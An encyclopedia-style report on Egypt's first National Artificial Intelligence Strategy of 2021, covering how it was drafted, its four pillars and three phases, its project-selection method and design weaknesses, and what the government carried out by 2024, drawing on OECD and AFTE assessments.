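# Egypt's first National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2021)

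## How Egypt came to write an AI strategy, 2014 to 2021

Egypt's first National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is a government plan to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into public services and the economy, train people to build and use it, and give Egypt a say in international talks about it. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence (NCAI) drew up the strategy, and the council's chair, Amr Talaat, the minister of communications and information technology, presented it in May 2021. It has four pillars: AI for government, AI for development, capacity building and international activities. It extends to 2030 but gives details only for a first phase, from 2020 to 2022. A second edition replaced it in January 2025.

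Dozens of countries have written such plans. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence's *National AI Strategy* defines them as coordinated sets of government policies, usually covering three to ten years, which aim to get the most benefit from AI at the least cost to the economy and society. A strategy of this kind is not a law, so it sets no penalties and gives nobody a right to sue. The council described its own as a high-level overview and a "living document" open to revision until 2030, rather than an operational plan. Egypt had no AI-specific law when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2024) reviewed its AI policy. As of July 2026, members of parliament had proposed bills and the government was drafting its own, according to *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026) by AFTE, an Egyptian group that campaigns for freedom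 of expression.

### From development programme to council

The AI strategy traces its origins to 2014, when the government began an economic and social reform programme called the Egypt Sustainable Development Strategy. The programme aimed at diversified growth, more efficient public spending and the United Nations' development goals, and the AI strategy presents AI as a means to those ends. It states only that the reforms began in 2014 and that AI could serve them, so Business Monthly's *Egypt's AI Roadmap* (2022) reads too much into the text when it dates the government's interest in AI itself to that year.

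Digital Egypt, a programme in progress since 2017, had a more direct influence. Under it the government was building digital services and data systems, and the strategy was meant to add AI functions to them. Ministries were also preparing to move to the New Administrative Capital, a new city east of Cairo. This influenced the strategy too, because the government wanted them to adopt new ways of working when they moved.

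The first visible work on AI itself dates from 2019, when the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) and the Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research jointly produced a first version of the strategy. The 2021 document lists this version in its bibliography but doesn't say where to find it, so it is hard to tell how much of the later text comes from it. In October 2019 Talaat's adviser on AI, Golestan (Sally) Radwan, told the press that MCIT would open the country's first AI research centre within three months, and that part of the centre's work would be teaching machines to take commands in Arabic. Enterprise's *Communications Ministry to inaugurate first AI center in 1Q2020* (2019) added that the government was working with Japan, France, Germany and China on its research base.

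The cabinet approved a draft resolution creating the NCAI on 21 November 2019. Egypt Today's *Cabinet approves establishing national artificial intelligence council* (2019), published the same day, reports that the meeting also dealt with a contract for locomotives and authority for the minister to sign agreements with Microsoft, ESRI, VMware and Teradata.

Accounts of who sits on the council differ. Egypt Today described a body attached to the cabinet, with several ministers and heads of public bodies as members. The council's own description also includes the private sector and independent experts. The OECD policy database entry, *National Council for AI*, lists only government representatives and a technical secretariat, and says the council reports to a ministry. The 2024 OECD review supports the wider description and notes that members also invite outside experts, depending on the topic.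 Officials clearly form the core of the council, but it is less clear how much standing the companies have.

The council's duties are easier to establish. It was to:

- write the strategy and devise a way of following up its implementation;
- set national priorities for AI applications, and identify ones that offer "smart, safe and sustainable" services;
- recommend policies on the technical, legal and economic framework;
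- review international agreements and cooperation with other countries;
- recommend training programmes and support for the AI industry.

Nothing on this list lets the council legislate or direct another ministry's spending. Egyptian officials told the OECD that the strategy had had a budget since 2020, but that most of it went to MCIT and no clear mandate set out what other ministries should contribute. The minister who chaired the council therefore also ran the ministry that held most of the strategy's money. In January 2026 the cabinet approved adding quantum computing and other emerging technologies to the council's mandate and changing its name to match, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Computing and Emerging Technologies*.

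A technical committee of the NCAI wrote the text that Talaat launched. The strategy's appendix lists twelve main contributors. Four were officials: Talaat, a deputy minister, Radwan and an ambassador from the foreign ministry. Six were academics, including Nagla Rizk of the American University in Cairo, Samhaa El Beltagy of New Giza University and Mohamed Zahran of New York University. The other two came from business, Islam Zekry, chief data scientist at the Commercial International Bank, and Ahmed Abaza of the start-up Synapse Analytics. Nobody on the list came from parliament or a campaigning organisation. AFTE complains that most of the contributors were technocrats, but it credits the first edition for naming them, because the second edition names no one. The OECD commended MCIT for bringing ministries, business and academia together, and suggested that civil society and ordinary citizens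 should have a larger role in future.

### Why the strategy has four dates

Depending on the source, the same strategy dates from 2019, 2020, January 2021 or May 2021.

The 2019 date comes chiefly from the OECD review, which describes MCIT as "launching" the strategy that year. The two ministries did produce their first version in 2019, and the council was founded that year. But the text the OECD analysed, with its four pillars and three phases, cannot date from 2019 in its published form, because it cites a count of Egyptian AI publications "as of 11/2020" and mentions the 2020 data protection law and the COVID-19 pandemic.

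The first phase began in 2020. On 11 August, more than nine months before the launch, Talaat told a UNESCO consultation that Egypt had already taken great steps in carrying out its strategy, according to Egypt Today's *Egypt takes great steps to implement its artificial intelligence strategy* (2020). In December the NCAI reviewed the strategy at its second meeting. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt's national AI council discusses using technology in agriculture, irrigation* (2020) lists sectors very close to those in the published version, including farming, water, health, planning, culture and industry. So Egypt had a plan and had begun work under it before the government launched it publicly.

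January 2021 is the hardest date to interpret. ESCWA's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), a catalogue entry by the United Nations commission for Western Asia, gives the date without linking it to any event. The strategy includes figures from November 2020, so the drafters most likely finished it in January.

Egypt publicly launched the strategy in May 2021. Talaat presented it in his opening speech at the World AI Show, an industry conference held online on 30 May, according to Digital Watch's *Egypt builds strong AI industry to serve development goals, official statement*. Two days later, Business Today Egypt's *Egypt developing a strong AI industry to drive development growth* (2021) reported that he had "unveiled" it under the slogan "Artificial Intelligence for Development and Prosperity". President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi also dates the launch to May 2021 in his foreword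 to the second edition, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*.

The full strategy went online a few weeks later on a national AI portal, ai.gov.eg, which Talaat announced at the council's fourth session in early July. Business Today Egypt reported the announcement on 5 July in *MCITMin announces launch of national AI platform* (2021). Radwan said the portal held the strategy in Arabic and English, Alaa El-Din reported in *Egypt's CIT Minister launches AI platform under National Council for Artificial Intelligence*. As a public document, the strategy therefore dates from 2021, and 30 May is the best single date for it.

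At the launch in May 2021, Talaat credited the government's efforts with raising Egypt's place in the Government AI Readiness Index, a yearly ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Egypt had climbed from 111th of 194 countries in 2019 to 56th of 172 in 2020. The 2020 ranking came out before the launch, so the text presented there cannot have caused the rise.

### What the drafters thought Egypt had and lacked

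The strategy's economic case rested on consultants' forecasts. PwC expected AI to contribute about 7.5% of Egypt's gross domestic product by 2030, which put the country seventh in its region, behind the Gulf states. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence called this forecast conservative and made raising AI's contribution one of the strategy's main objectives. The council did not test the forecast, and a later chapter of the strategy gives the figure as 7.7%.

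A list of the country's strengths and weaknesses followed, with people first among the strengths. State faculties of computers and information had 24,093 undergraduates in 2018/19, about twice the 11,863 enrolled five years earlier. Adding computer engineering departments, science faculties and private universities brought the total to 49,819. Seven faculties had opened as AI faculties or been renamed as such in 2019 and 2020, and at least ten more were planned.

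These figures count computing students, few of whom were specialising in AI. The strategy's chapter on training describes most university AI courses as too theoretical to prepare graduates for jobs, and the strategy lists a shortage of experts able to build and run AI systems as a weakness. It also reports that only 74 of the 1,232 academic staff in the state computing faculties were full professors, while almost two thirds were assistant lecturers or teaching assistants.

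The count of companies is less precise. About 60 firms were "actively working on AI applications", with no explanation of what qualified a firm for the list. Another passage gives a figure of over 30 companies that worked mainly on AI and had more than 30 employees each. The French car-parts maker Valeo employed over 1,900 people on autonomous vehicles at its Egyptian branch, which shows that large engineering teams could work from Egypt, though in this case for a foreign owner.

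The strategy lists data as both a strength and a weakness. The state had gathered a comprehensive database on its citizens, including health and social records, and several organisations held collections of Arabic text. But institutions did not release their data for research, and government databases were poorly connected, which left duplicate, inconsistent and inaccurate records. Machine learning finds patterns in large numbers of examples, so even a ministry with many files has little to train a system on if it cannot match them.

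Universities and national research institutes also lacked the computing power to run AI applications, and internet connections were too slow to send large datasets elsewhere for processing. Organisations in this position usually rent capacity from a big cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but none of these companies had a data centre in Egypt, and Egyptian rules prevented data from leaving the country. Together, these two obstacles cut Egyptian organisations off from rented computing and from the ready-made AI services that cloud companies keep up to date. They had to write such tools from scratch or pay a supplier to install them on local machines. The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy described these options as slow and expensive, with no guarantee of later updates.

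The council called this a serious obstacle but declared Egypt's infrastructure plans outside the document's scope, a large omission for an AI strategy. In 2024 the OECD still found a shortage of domestic cloud services and AI computing, and noted that the strategy gave no details of the capacity the country had or needed.

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy warned that the departure of scientists and engineers could harm Egypt's AI sector more than anything else, because the industry depends on talent. This was a difficulty for a plan built around training, since good graduates could also find jobs abroad. The strategy saw emigrants as a partial remedy because it considered many of them willing to help. It suggested that a new AI centre could hire Egyptians with foreign doctorates, or take on prominent researchers abroad as part-time remote consultants. Egypt was still having trouble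 keeping trained people in the country when the OECD carried out its review.

### A plan for narrow systems

The strategy also rests on the view that all existing AI is narrow, meaning that it performs one task at or above human level. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence wrote that these systems usually rely on data and work in one specific setting. General AI, which could do anything a person can, "remains the subject of science-fiction films to this day", and the council saw no current path to it.

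Much of the plan follows from the idea that each AI system does one job. On that view, a country needs a separate project for each problem, with its own data and experts, such as one to detect eye disease in diabetics and another to manage irrigation. The drafters also wanted models that many organisations could share, but their example, software that reads Arabic text in images, still performs a single task. They did not foresee large language models, which handle many tasks with one system and which the second edition had to account for.

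They named unemployment as the most notable risk of AI, and also worried about bias, weak regulation and the loss of nuance when machines process language. Because Egypt had so many workers to employ, they argued that AI in farming should improve the work and reduce problems such as child labour, not automate for its own sake. In factories, AI should make Egyptian goods more competitive without aiming to cut the workforce.

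## What the 2021 strategy promised and how it was meant to work

In 2021, the National Council for Artificial Intelligence set out a vision in which Egypt would use AI to reach its sustainable development goals, for the benefit of all Egyptians. Egypt would also help lead cooperation on AI among African and Arab countries and take an active role internationally. The council's mission was to "create an AI industry in Egypt", which meant building up skills, technology, companies, infrastructure and rules together.

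The drafters first asked whether Egypt needed an AI strategy at all. In *Egypt’s AI strategy is more about development than AI*, an article for the OECD's AI policy website, members of the Egyptian side recalled considering a more protectionist approach, since many of the country's industries still relied on labour. They decided that AI would reach Egypt regardless, and that they would rather join the international discussion early than have the technology imposed on them. This helps to explain why half of the strategy's vision concerned diplomacy, even though it was a plan for a domestic industry.

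### The four pillars and their targets

Each pillar had targets for Phase 1, which covered training and pilots. Pilots are small trials of an AI system in one setting that help officials decide whether to use it more widely.

| Pillar | Main targets for Phase 1 |
|---|---|
| AI for government | At least ten pilots a year; at least fifty sessions a year with public bodies to look for uses of AI; a catalogue of possible uses up to 2030 |
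| AI for development | At least 19 pilots: five in agriculture, five in health, five in culture and language, two in infrastructure and manufacturing, two in economic planning. Three of the 19 to reach full scale |
| Capacity building | At least ten new AI departments or colleges; at least three postgraduate programmes, with 5,000 graduates a year between them |
| International activities | A unified African AI strategy and a unified Arab one; cooperation agreements with at least ten countries |

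AI for government was meant to make public services faster and better, and to improve decisions inside the state. The council named two obstacles. Government had no coherent map of where it could use AI, and collecting data from officials took a long time. The yearly sessions and the catalogue addressed the missing map, but there was no target for speeding up data collection.

The council's suggested uses in government included routing letters, correcting data-entry errors and drafting replies from members of parliament to citizens. The council also listed "public sentiment gauging" alongside briefing reports and staff succession planning, with no indication that it needed extra safeguards. AFTE objects to this use in particular, arguing that public opinion in Egypt is already under various forms of control, so a tool for measuring it could become a tool for surveillance.

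AI for development covered the sectors where the council expected the largest social benefit. Agriculture employed more than 8 million people, about 32% of the workforce. Egypt had too few pathologists and radiologists, especially in rural areas. Work on Arabic would give the government its own language tools, which it could run without sending data to a foreign cloud service. At least one pilot in each of agriculture, health and language had to reach full scale. In the other two areas, a pilot only had to end with "next steps determined", and a ministry could meet that target by deciding to stop the project.

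The council described at some length how AI could give credit scores to people and small firms with no borrowing history, but it set no target for finance pilots and left banking to Phase 2.

Ten government pilots a year for three years, plus the 19 development pilots, would total 49. The total would be lower if some projects counted under both pillars, but the council did not make clear whether they could.

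The council called capacity building "arguably the most important pillar" and possibly the hardest to carry out. It wanted to reach everyone from schoolchildren to ministers. Besides the targets in the table, every computing department in the country was to offer at least two undergraduate AI courses, and every government body was to hold AI sessions for its leaders. The council also wanted to train "domain experts", such as an agronomist who takes a data science course and then joins an AI farming project. The agronomist can tell the engineers whether 95% accuracy is good enough for the task, which they may be unable to judge themselves.

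The drafters estimated how many people each programme should train using two pyramids, one for technical jobs and one for non-technical ones, with many people at the base and a few specialists at the top. They used this model "in the absence of reliable market data and forecasts", according to *Egypt’s AI strategy is more about development than AI*. The training targets were therefore probably based more on this rough model than on any survey of employers' needs.

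Egypt had more control over some of the international targets than others. It could sign agreements with any ten willing governments and send experts to the three international organisations that the council wanted it to work with on responsible AI. For the unified strategies, Egypt had to propose working groups at the African Union and the Arab League and then produce a text for each region. It could make the proposals alone, but a unified strategy needed the agreement of dozens of other states.

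### Four enablers and three phases

Under the pillars the council placed four enablers, conditions on which all the other work depended:

- Governance covered laws, ethics and monitoring. The council planned a group of its own on AI ethics and a set of guidelines, which became the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI.
- Data covered how the state collects, protects, shares and uses information, with a classification by sensitivity. The council also hoped that data could bring the government revenue.
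- Infrastructure meant fair access to computing power, storage and networks.
- Ecosystem meant companies, start-ups, universities and civil society. Its targets included ten new AI start-ups a year from incubators and five hackathons a year, which are short contests to build software.

The council's table of main initiatives included no separate targets for data or infrastructure. A timetable for Phase 1 did list a data strategy and a data governance plan, but with no measure of success for either. These gaps are hard to understand, because the council had already named poorly connected databases and the lack of a local cloud as obstacles to AI in Egypt. A ministry could run a pilot on a small, clean set of records despite both problems, but it would run into them when it tried to extend the system nationwide.

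The strategy had three phases. Phase 1, "Prove the Value", was to end in 2022. Phase 2 would take another three years, bring in sectors such as education and banking, and spread AI through what the council called a "Paperless, Collaborative, and Smart" government. It would also turn to school and university students, whereas Phase 1 concentrated on graduates, professionals and the general public. Phase 3 would continue until 2030 and strengthen basic research, ties between universities and industry, and technically ambitious start-ups. The council hoped that AI literacy would be as common as literacy by the end of Phase 3.

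These dates were not firm. The council's own timetable for Phase 1 has a column for 2023, and the OECD gives the phases as 2020–2023, 2024–2027 and 2028–2030. Phase 1 can therefore be judged against either of two deadlines, a year apart.

### From an idea to a working system

The council designed a three-stage funnel for choosing projects: Explore, Plan and Execute. It would sort all projects by stage periodically, ideally every six months, so that new ideas could enter while older ones went into use.

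In the Explore stage, committees of business experts, academics, researchers and likely users would propose ideas. For each one they would describe the problem, the data and money it needed, and whether AI was the right solution. They would then give the idea three scores from 1 to 5:

- Feasibility depended on whether the data, technology, skilled people and funding were available, how soon the system could be ready and how widely it could spread.
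- Importance depended on how well the idea fitted the strategy, how many people had the problem, and whether the project would raise Egypt's place in international AI rankings.
- Urgency depended on whether the problem was a major one for Egypt at the time and what would happen if nobody acted.

The highest-scoring ideas would move on. The council set no weights for the three scores and no pass mark, so each committee would have to decide whether an urgent but difficult project should rank above an easy one that mattered less.

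None of the scoring questions deals with lost jobs, biased results or privacy either, so an idea could score 5 three times and still be bad for the people it affected. Yet in their article for the OECD's site, the Egyptian side promised a thorough impact assessment of every AI project, including possible job losses. They gave the example of a large telecoms operator that avoided layoffs by redesigning the jobs of a whole department after AI replaced its work, though they admitted that the case was exceptional.

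In the Plan stage, a team would build the system, test it on real data, and present the results to a committee of experts. The committee would look for a large benefit, the ability to work at scale, a case for funding mass use, and the ability to work outside the setting where the system was trained. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence illustrated the last requirement with credit scoring. If a lender trains a system on its own past decisions, the system learns that lender's appetite for risk and its biases, and may misjudge other lenders' customers.

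The Execute stage would put approved systems into everyday use. Engineers would connect them to each organisation's computers and monitor their accuracy, while managers trained staff and changed working routines.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that diabetes causes and that can lead to blindness, shows how an idea might pass through all this. The council recommended it as a use of AI because Egypt had so few medical specialists. A committee might give it 4 for feasibility, 5 for importance and 4 for urgency. (These scores are illustrative, as the strategy contains no worked example.)

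In the Plan stage, the team would collect photographs of retinas and ask eye doctors to mark the ones that show disease. It would train a model on most of the photographs and test it on the rest. It would also need to test the model on photographs from another hospital, because a model trained only on images from one type of camera may fail on those from another. The committee would want to know how many sick patients the system missed, how many healthy ones it sent to a specialist unnecessarily, and how much it would cost to add each new clinic.

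If the committee approved, clinics could connect to the finished model and send it their pictures. Engineers would check whether the incoming pictures were changing in ways that made the model less accurate. The clinics would have to make sure someone called in the patients with positive results.

Arabic text recognition would be easier to spread because the council had in mind a "pre-trained" model, which organisations with little good data of their own could use straight away. A ministry could digitise its paper files without first collecting examples to train it.

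The council also distinguished three ways of dividing decisions between people and AI. The AI might decide and act by itself, as with traffic lights. It might decide but leave people to act, as with leaks in pipelines. Or it might only make a recommendation, as with credit and hiring. Eye screening would fit best in this last group, with a doctor making the diagnosis. AFTE fears that human oversight could become a formality as AI spreads, and wants the strategy to state the expected level of risk for each use. The concern is serious in hiring, where a manager may look only at the candidates the system ranks highest.

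### Who would build the projects

A Center of Excellence under MCIT would look for projects with ministries and companies, supervise them and employ researchers of its own. The Applied Innovation Center later took on this work. In a standard project, MCIT would agree on a problem with the organisation that had it, find a technology company through a public tender, sign the contract and take delivery of a pilot. The council described four models:

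- In co-development, MCIT, the organisation with the problem and a technology company form one team. The company trains the others, and the organisation contributes its knowledge of the subject.
- In direct implementation, a company installs a product that is already mature, while Egyptian staff follow its work to learn from it.
- In an AI competition, start-ups and researchers build a basic version of a product. The prize money pays for developing the full one, with mentoring from MCIT and its partners.
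- In rapid prototyping, a small unit quickly builds trial versions of ideas that nobody has yet shown to be feasible. A successful one becomes a full project under another model.

Co-development was the most distinctive of these because of its intellectual property terms. The partners would share the rights to the pilot. A separate commercial agreement would then usually let the Egyptian government use the product in Egypt and the technology company sell it abroad.

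A government with little money could offer a company a real problem, expert knowledge and a first customer, and get a working system and trained staff in return. But the council also wanted Egypt to export AI, and its Phase 1 timetable included a "pipeline" of exportable solutions. Under the usual terms, the income from foreign sales would go to the technology company, which might be foreign. The council's description of the model also does not specify what the company may do with any public data that went into the product.

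The council also tried to favour local firms by suggesting that most government projects go to Egyptian companies, or to international ones with an office in Egypt, as long as their price or quality at least matched their rivals'. For large projects, a foreign bidder would need an Egyptian partner.

### Weaknesses in the design

The strategy has no budget. The council wanted a document on costs, benefits, risks and payback time for every system that passed its tests, but it gave no total cost for Phase 1. The OECD reviewed the strategy in 2024 and still found no public budget dedicated to it.

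This was a particular problem for projects that involved several ministries. People the OECD interviewed said that each project needed its own budget approval, and that the process was so cumbersome that even projects with money could stop unexpectedly. The council's method included a stage for testing ideas but no reliable way to fund the ones that worked. The OECD recommended giving each relevant public body a dedicated budget and a clear mandate, such as one AI project per ministry.

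Some of the training targets were also out of proportion to the education system. State computing faculties produced 3,357 graduates in 2018/19, or 4,576 if computer engineering departments, science faculties and private universities are included. The council wanted 5,000 people a year to complete postgraduate AI programmes, more than all of these first-degree graduates combined.

The target was possible in principle, because older graduates and people from other subjects could enrol, and the council's idea of a postgraduate programme included non-degree courses lasting only weeks. But if such courses count towards the 5,000, the figure is a poor guide to how many people could build an AI system.

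The council's plans for technical schools have a similar problem. About 2 million students attended these schools, and one of the council's measures of progress was having an AI educator for every 25 students. That would require 80,000 educators if it applied to all the students. The council may have meant only students who took AI courses, but it didn't give a number or a date.

The council's monitoring plan listed more than sixty indicators but set no target value for any of them. Many count activity, such as committees formed, events held, papers published and mentions in the news. A ministry could do well on all of these without improving public services. Other indicators would measure benefits, including cost savings, the time an investment takes to pay for itself, and the jobs and salaries of people who complete the training. To judge progress on those, the council would have needed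 figures from before the projects began. It included almost none, and it used a forecast for Saudi Arabia to illustrate how AI could add value across industries.

Egypt's place in the Government AI Readiness Index was another indicator, and the scoring of new ideas also rewarded projects that might improve it. Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024) show why this was risky in *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*. They found that the index gave a country zero for open data if its data source had no information on that country, and that the source covered only 23 African states. They also found that its measure of engineering education relied on a university ranking that included only two African countries, South Africa and Egypt. A country's position can therefore depend on who collected data about it as well as on what its government has done.

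The arrangements for checking results also had little independence. The Center of Excellence would look for projects, supervise them and then help measure their impact on the organisations that used them. MCIT would sign the contracts, and its minister chaired the council that tracked progress. The OECD asked Egypt to set targets, monitoring plans and dates for reporting interim results, but it did not object to these overlapping roles.

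The National Council for Artificial Intelligence could answer at least some of these criticisms. It had called the strategy a "living document" and not an operational plan, and had promised a data strategy, sector plans and further editions detailing the later phases. That is a reasonable defence of the thin treatment of Phases 2 and 3, since nobody could have costed them sensibly in 2021. The defence is weaker for Phase 1, which the council said it had set out in detail and which had only 19 months left when Talaat presented the strategy.

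## What was carried out, 2020 to 2024

By the end of 2022, the original deadline for Phase 1, Egypt had a working AI centre, a new university, several training schemes and a leading role in African and Arab talks on AI. Judging by public records, it had far fewer pilot projects than the council had planned.

Most of what is known comes from two accounts. In the strategy's second edition, the NCAI lists achievements under each of the four pillars but doesn't compare them with the targets. The OECD's 2024 review is fuller and more critical. OECD staff interviewed people online in 2022 and visited Egypt that November, speaking to officials, academics, start-up managers and companies such as Dell and Teradata. They combined the interviews with OECD statistics and compared Egypt's policies with the ten OECD AI Principles. Five of these concern values such as fairness and accountability, and five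 concern policy, including research funding and skills.

The review was part of a cooperation programme between the OECD and Egypt and was not an independent audit. Much of its information about projects came from Egyptian officials. At least five of the people thanked in the review for interviews, including Golestan Radwan and Ahmed Abaza, had also helped write the strategy.

The table compares the main targets with these two accounts. "No evidence found" means neither account contains a result, so a ministry may still have met the target.

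| Phase 1 target | Result | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI for government** | | | |
| Ten pilots a year | Partly met | Some courts used AI transcription; no yearly count | OECD |
| Fifty sessions a year with public bodies | No evidence found | Knowledge of AI still varied widely between public bodies | OECD |
| Catalogue of uses up to 2030 | No evidence found | No mention of a catalogue | OECD; second edition |
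| Charter for Responsible AI | Met | Launched in April 2023 | OECD |
| **AI for development** | | | |
| Five agriculture pilots, one at full scale | Partly met | Tools for mapping land use and crops | OECD |
| Five health pilots, one at full scale | Partly met | Telemedicine and eye screening; mass screening in preparation | OECD |
| Five culture and language pilots, one at full scale | Partly met | One speech recognition system | OECD; second edition |
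| Two infrastructure and manufacturing pilots | No evidence found | Infrastructure projects under way or in negotiation | OECD |
| Two economic planning pilots | No evidence found | No mention of a pilot | OECD; second edition |
| **Capacity building** | | | |
| Ten new AI departments or colleges | Partly met | Eight universities with AI faculties, on a loose count | OECD |
| Three postgraduate programmes, 5,000 graduates a year | Partly met | About 1,600 people on two programmes by the end of 2022 | OECD |
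| New technology university | Met | Egypt University of Informatics, founded in 2021 | OECD |
| Two AI courses in every computing department | No evidence found | Specialised courses still uncommon outside top Cairo universities | OECD |
| **International activities** | | | |
| African working group and strategy | Partly met | Egypt chaired the group, which was still drafting | OECD |
| Arab working group and strategy | Partly met | Egypt chaired the group, which produced a first draft | OECD |
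| Ten cooperation agreements | Partly met | Agreements with Singapore and France, and an unstated number of others | OECD |
| Experts in three international organisations | Met | UNESCO, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, among others | OECD |
| **Ecosystem** | | | |
| Ten new AI start-ups a year from incubators | No evidence found | 21 AI start-ups active in 2021; no support scheme specific to AI | OECD |
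| Five hackathons a year | Partly met | At least two large events | OECD |

MCIT did best on targets it could largely meet itself or with one partner, such as founding a university or sending experts abroad. Pilots were harder because another ministry had to supply the problem, the data and often the money. The OECD found AIC systems in four areas, six further projects under way and five in negotiation. Even including those in negotiation, that makes about fifteen, against a target of up to 49. Other public bodies may have run pilots, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

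### The Applied Innovation Center and its systems

MCIT set up the AIC in 2020, and the OECD describes it as the strategy's main implementing arm. A project normally began when a ministry or other public body brought the centre a problem, which helped ensure that somebody wanted the result. But some public bodies understood AI well while others lacked basic awareness of it, so the choice of projects probably depended partly on which officials already knew what to ask for.

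**Court transcription.** The AIC built a speech recognition system that turns spoken Egyptian Arabic into text for court minutes. The task is difficult because spoken Arabic differs greatly between countries and from the formal Arabic of most written texts. In the second edition, the NCAI reports 94.1% accuracy and calls it the highest in the world for the Egyptian accent. It does not describe the test behind the figure, and neither does the OECD.

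Without the test, it is hard to know what 94.1% means. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If the AIC subtracted this rate from 100% to get its accuracy figure, the system made about 59 errors in every 1,000 words. Some would be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse the meaning of a statement. The result also depends heavily on the recordings. A judge reading aloud into a microphone is much easier to transcribe than a lawyer and a witness interrupting each other. To show that its system was the best in the world, the AIC would have had to test rival systems on the same recordings.

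When the OECD did its review, courts were using the system to transcribe sentences given by judges, not whole hearings. *Egypt to integrate AI transcription tools in courtrooms* (Hashem, 2024) reported that the justice and communications ministries signed an agreement in August 2024 to bring the system to all criminal and economic courtrooms. The agreement also covered special applications in 66 courtrooms that review pretrial detention. The system had therefore gone beyond a laboratory trial, but national use was still only planned well after Phase 1. Since pretrial detention hearings decide whether people stay in custody, the ministries had good reason to publish the system's error rate on real hearings.

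MCIT had also signed a research agreement on Arabic speech recognition with the Chinese company iFlytek, according to Enterprise's *Egypt signs Arabic Chinese language research agreement with Iflytek* (2020). It is unclear whether the court system used any of that research. Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt launches AI-powered remote litigation system*, which covers a later launch in Alexandria, credits Egyptian engineers at the AIC with the whole system and reports an accuracy of over 96%, again without describing a test.

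**Health screening.** The AIC developed a telemedicine platform and an application that looks for signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The Egyptian Gazette reported agreements with two universities for joint research on such a system. At the time of the OECD review, the AIC was preparing to use AI to screen one million people for the disease, and the review describes the scheme as still in development.

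The OECD gives no results from tests on patients. An accuracy figure alone would not show how well the program detects disease. If 10 of every 100 people screened had the disease, a program that declared everyone healthy would be 90% accurate but miss all 10. Egypt Innovate's *Egypt's ICT sector achievements in 2025* gives an accuracy of about 90% for the AIC's later breast cancer system, and the same caution applies to that figure.

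**Agriculture.** The AIC worked with the Agriculture Research Center, a public institute, on a system to manage land use, predict harvests, reduce water use and monitor crop health. The finished parts used aerial data and digital maps to record land use and where each crop was growing, so officials could get up-to-date statistics for the whole country or for one region.

This may have been the farming project closest to full scale, since it was meant to support national decisions. But the OECD does not say how many officials used it or how often its maps matched what was in the fields. The OECD also credits the government with using AI to improve harvests and save water, but gives no figure for either.

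**Computing.** The NCAI also lists a high-performance computer with 68 graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once and are the standard chips for training AI. The NCAI doesn't name the GPU model, so the computer's power is unknown. A computer of this size can train models for a single task, such as transcribing speech or reading eye scans, but it is far too small to train a large language model from scratch on the scale of the leading AI companies.

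The AIC could also use a supercomputer at MCIT's data centre near Cairo, which may be the same machine. The Bibliotheca Alexandrina, a large public library and research centre, had replaced its supercomputer with one almost ten times as powerful. Officials told the OECD they didn't know how much hardware suitable for AI the country had. People in the industry described problems importing GPUs, which had become more expensive because the Egyptian pound had fallen.

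### New faculties and training schemes

The OECD counts eight public and private universities with AI faculties, against a target of ten, but its list includes some that taught AI within engineering or computer science. Port Said University offered AI training through its engineering faculty and had no computer science faculty. Assiut University and the American University in Cairo let computer science students specialise in AI. The Arab Academy for Science, Technology and Maritime Transport did have a College of Artificial Intelligence, but it opened in September 2019, before Phase 1 began. The list also omits Cairo University's Faculty of Computers and Artificial Intelligence.

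MCIT and the higher education ministry founded Egypt University of Informatics in the New Administrative Capital in 2021. The university covers more than AI, although the OECD at one point describes it as specialising in AI. Alam Rakamy reported that its first students graduated in 2025 from faculties of computing, business technology, and digital arts and design.

The best training figures are for courses at the Information Technology Institute, MCIT's training body. Its AI-Pro programme, run with the French engineering school EPITA, gave graduates nine months of free training. It had trained 600 people by the end of 2022, and another 100 were enrolled. A postgraduate diploma of the same name, run with Amazon Web Services, started in April 2021 and attracted 1,000 learners by the end of 2022. The OECD doesn't say how many finished.

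If the two groups did not overlap and everyone on the diploma finished it, there were 1,600 graduates in total, less than a third of the target of 5,000 a year. Other programmes would add to this, but probably not enough to meet the target. More people wanted places at the institute than it could take.

MCIT also ran four schemes under the name "Digital Egypt Generations":

- Builders pays for outstanding graduates to take a professional master's degree from a foreign university.
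- Pioneers trains university students and graduates from all subjects.
- Cubs is for school pupils in grades 7 to 11.
- Marvels is for those in grades 4 to 6.

These schemes teach digital skills in general, with AI as one subject among several. The NCAI gives no enrolment figures for them in the second edition, so readers cannot tell from it how many people learned to build or use AI through them.

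Employers were less satisfied than students. Managers of AI start-ups told the OECD that entry-level staff were easy to find but needed more training before they could do machine learning well. Senior specialists were scarce. More people with AI skills left Egypt than arrived in 2021, according to LinkedIn data, and many graduates who stayed could work remotely for foreign companies. The OECD recommended research centres that would give skilled people interesting work in Egypt.

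### African, Arab and international work

In March 2021, two months before the strategy's launch, Egypt became the first Arab and the first African country to adhere to the OECD AI Principles. Adherence is a political commitment, and countries that ignore the principles face no penalty. But it brought Egypt into the OECD's regular work on AI policy, which led to the 2024 review.

Egypt proposed an African Union working group on AI and became the group's chair. The group was to agree on common African positions, share expertise in AI education, plan large joint projects in fields such as farming, and draft a strategy for the continent. It was still working on the strategy when the OECD wrote its review. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, after Phase 1 had ended. It is hard to tell how much of the text came from the Egyptian-led group.

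The Arab League set up a similar group, also on Egypt's initiative. Egypt was elected to chair it, which Diallo and colleagues describe as a sign of respect from its neighbours. By 2024 the group had produced a first draft of a common Arab strategy.

Egypt also held the vice-chair of the UNESCO expert group that prepared the first text on AI ethics. Its most practical agreement with an individual country came in July 2021, when AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI centre, agreed to train Egyptian staff, help them set up an equivalent centre and monitor its work for a year. A declaration with France in November covered government services, training and business links, but mostly in general terms.

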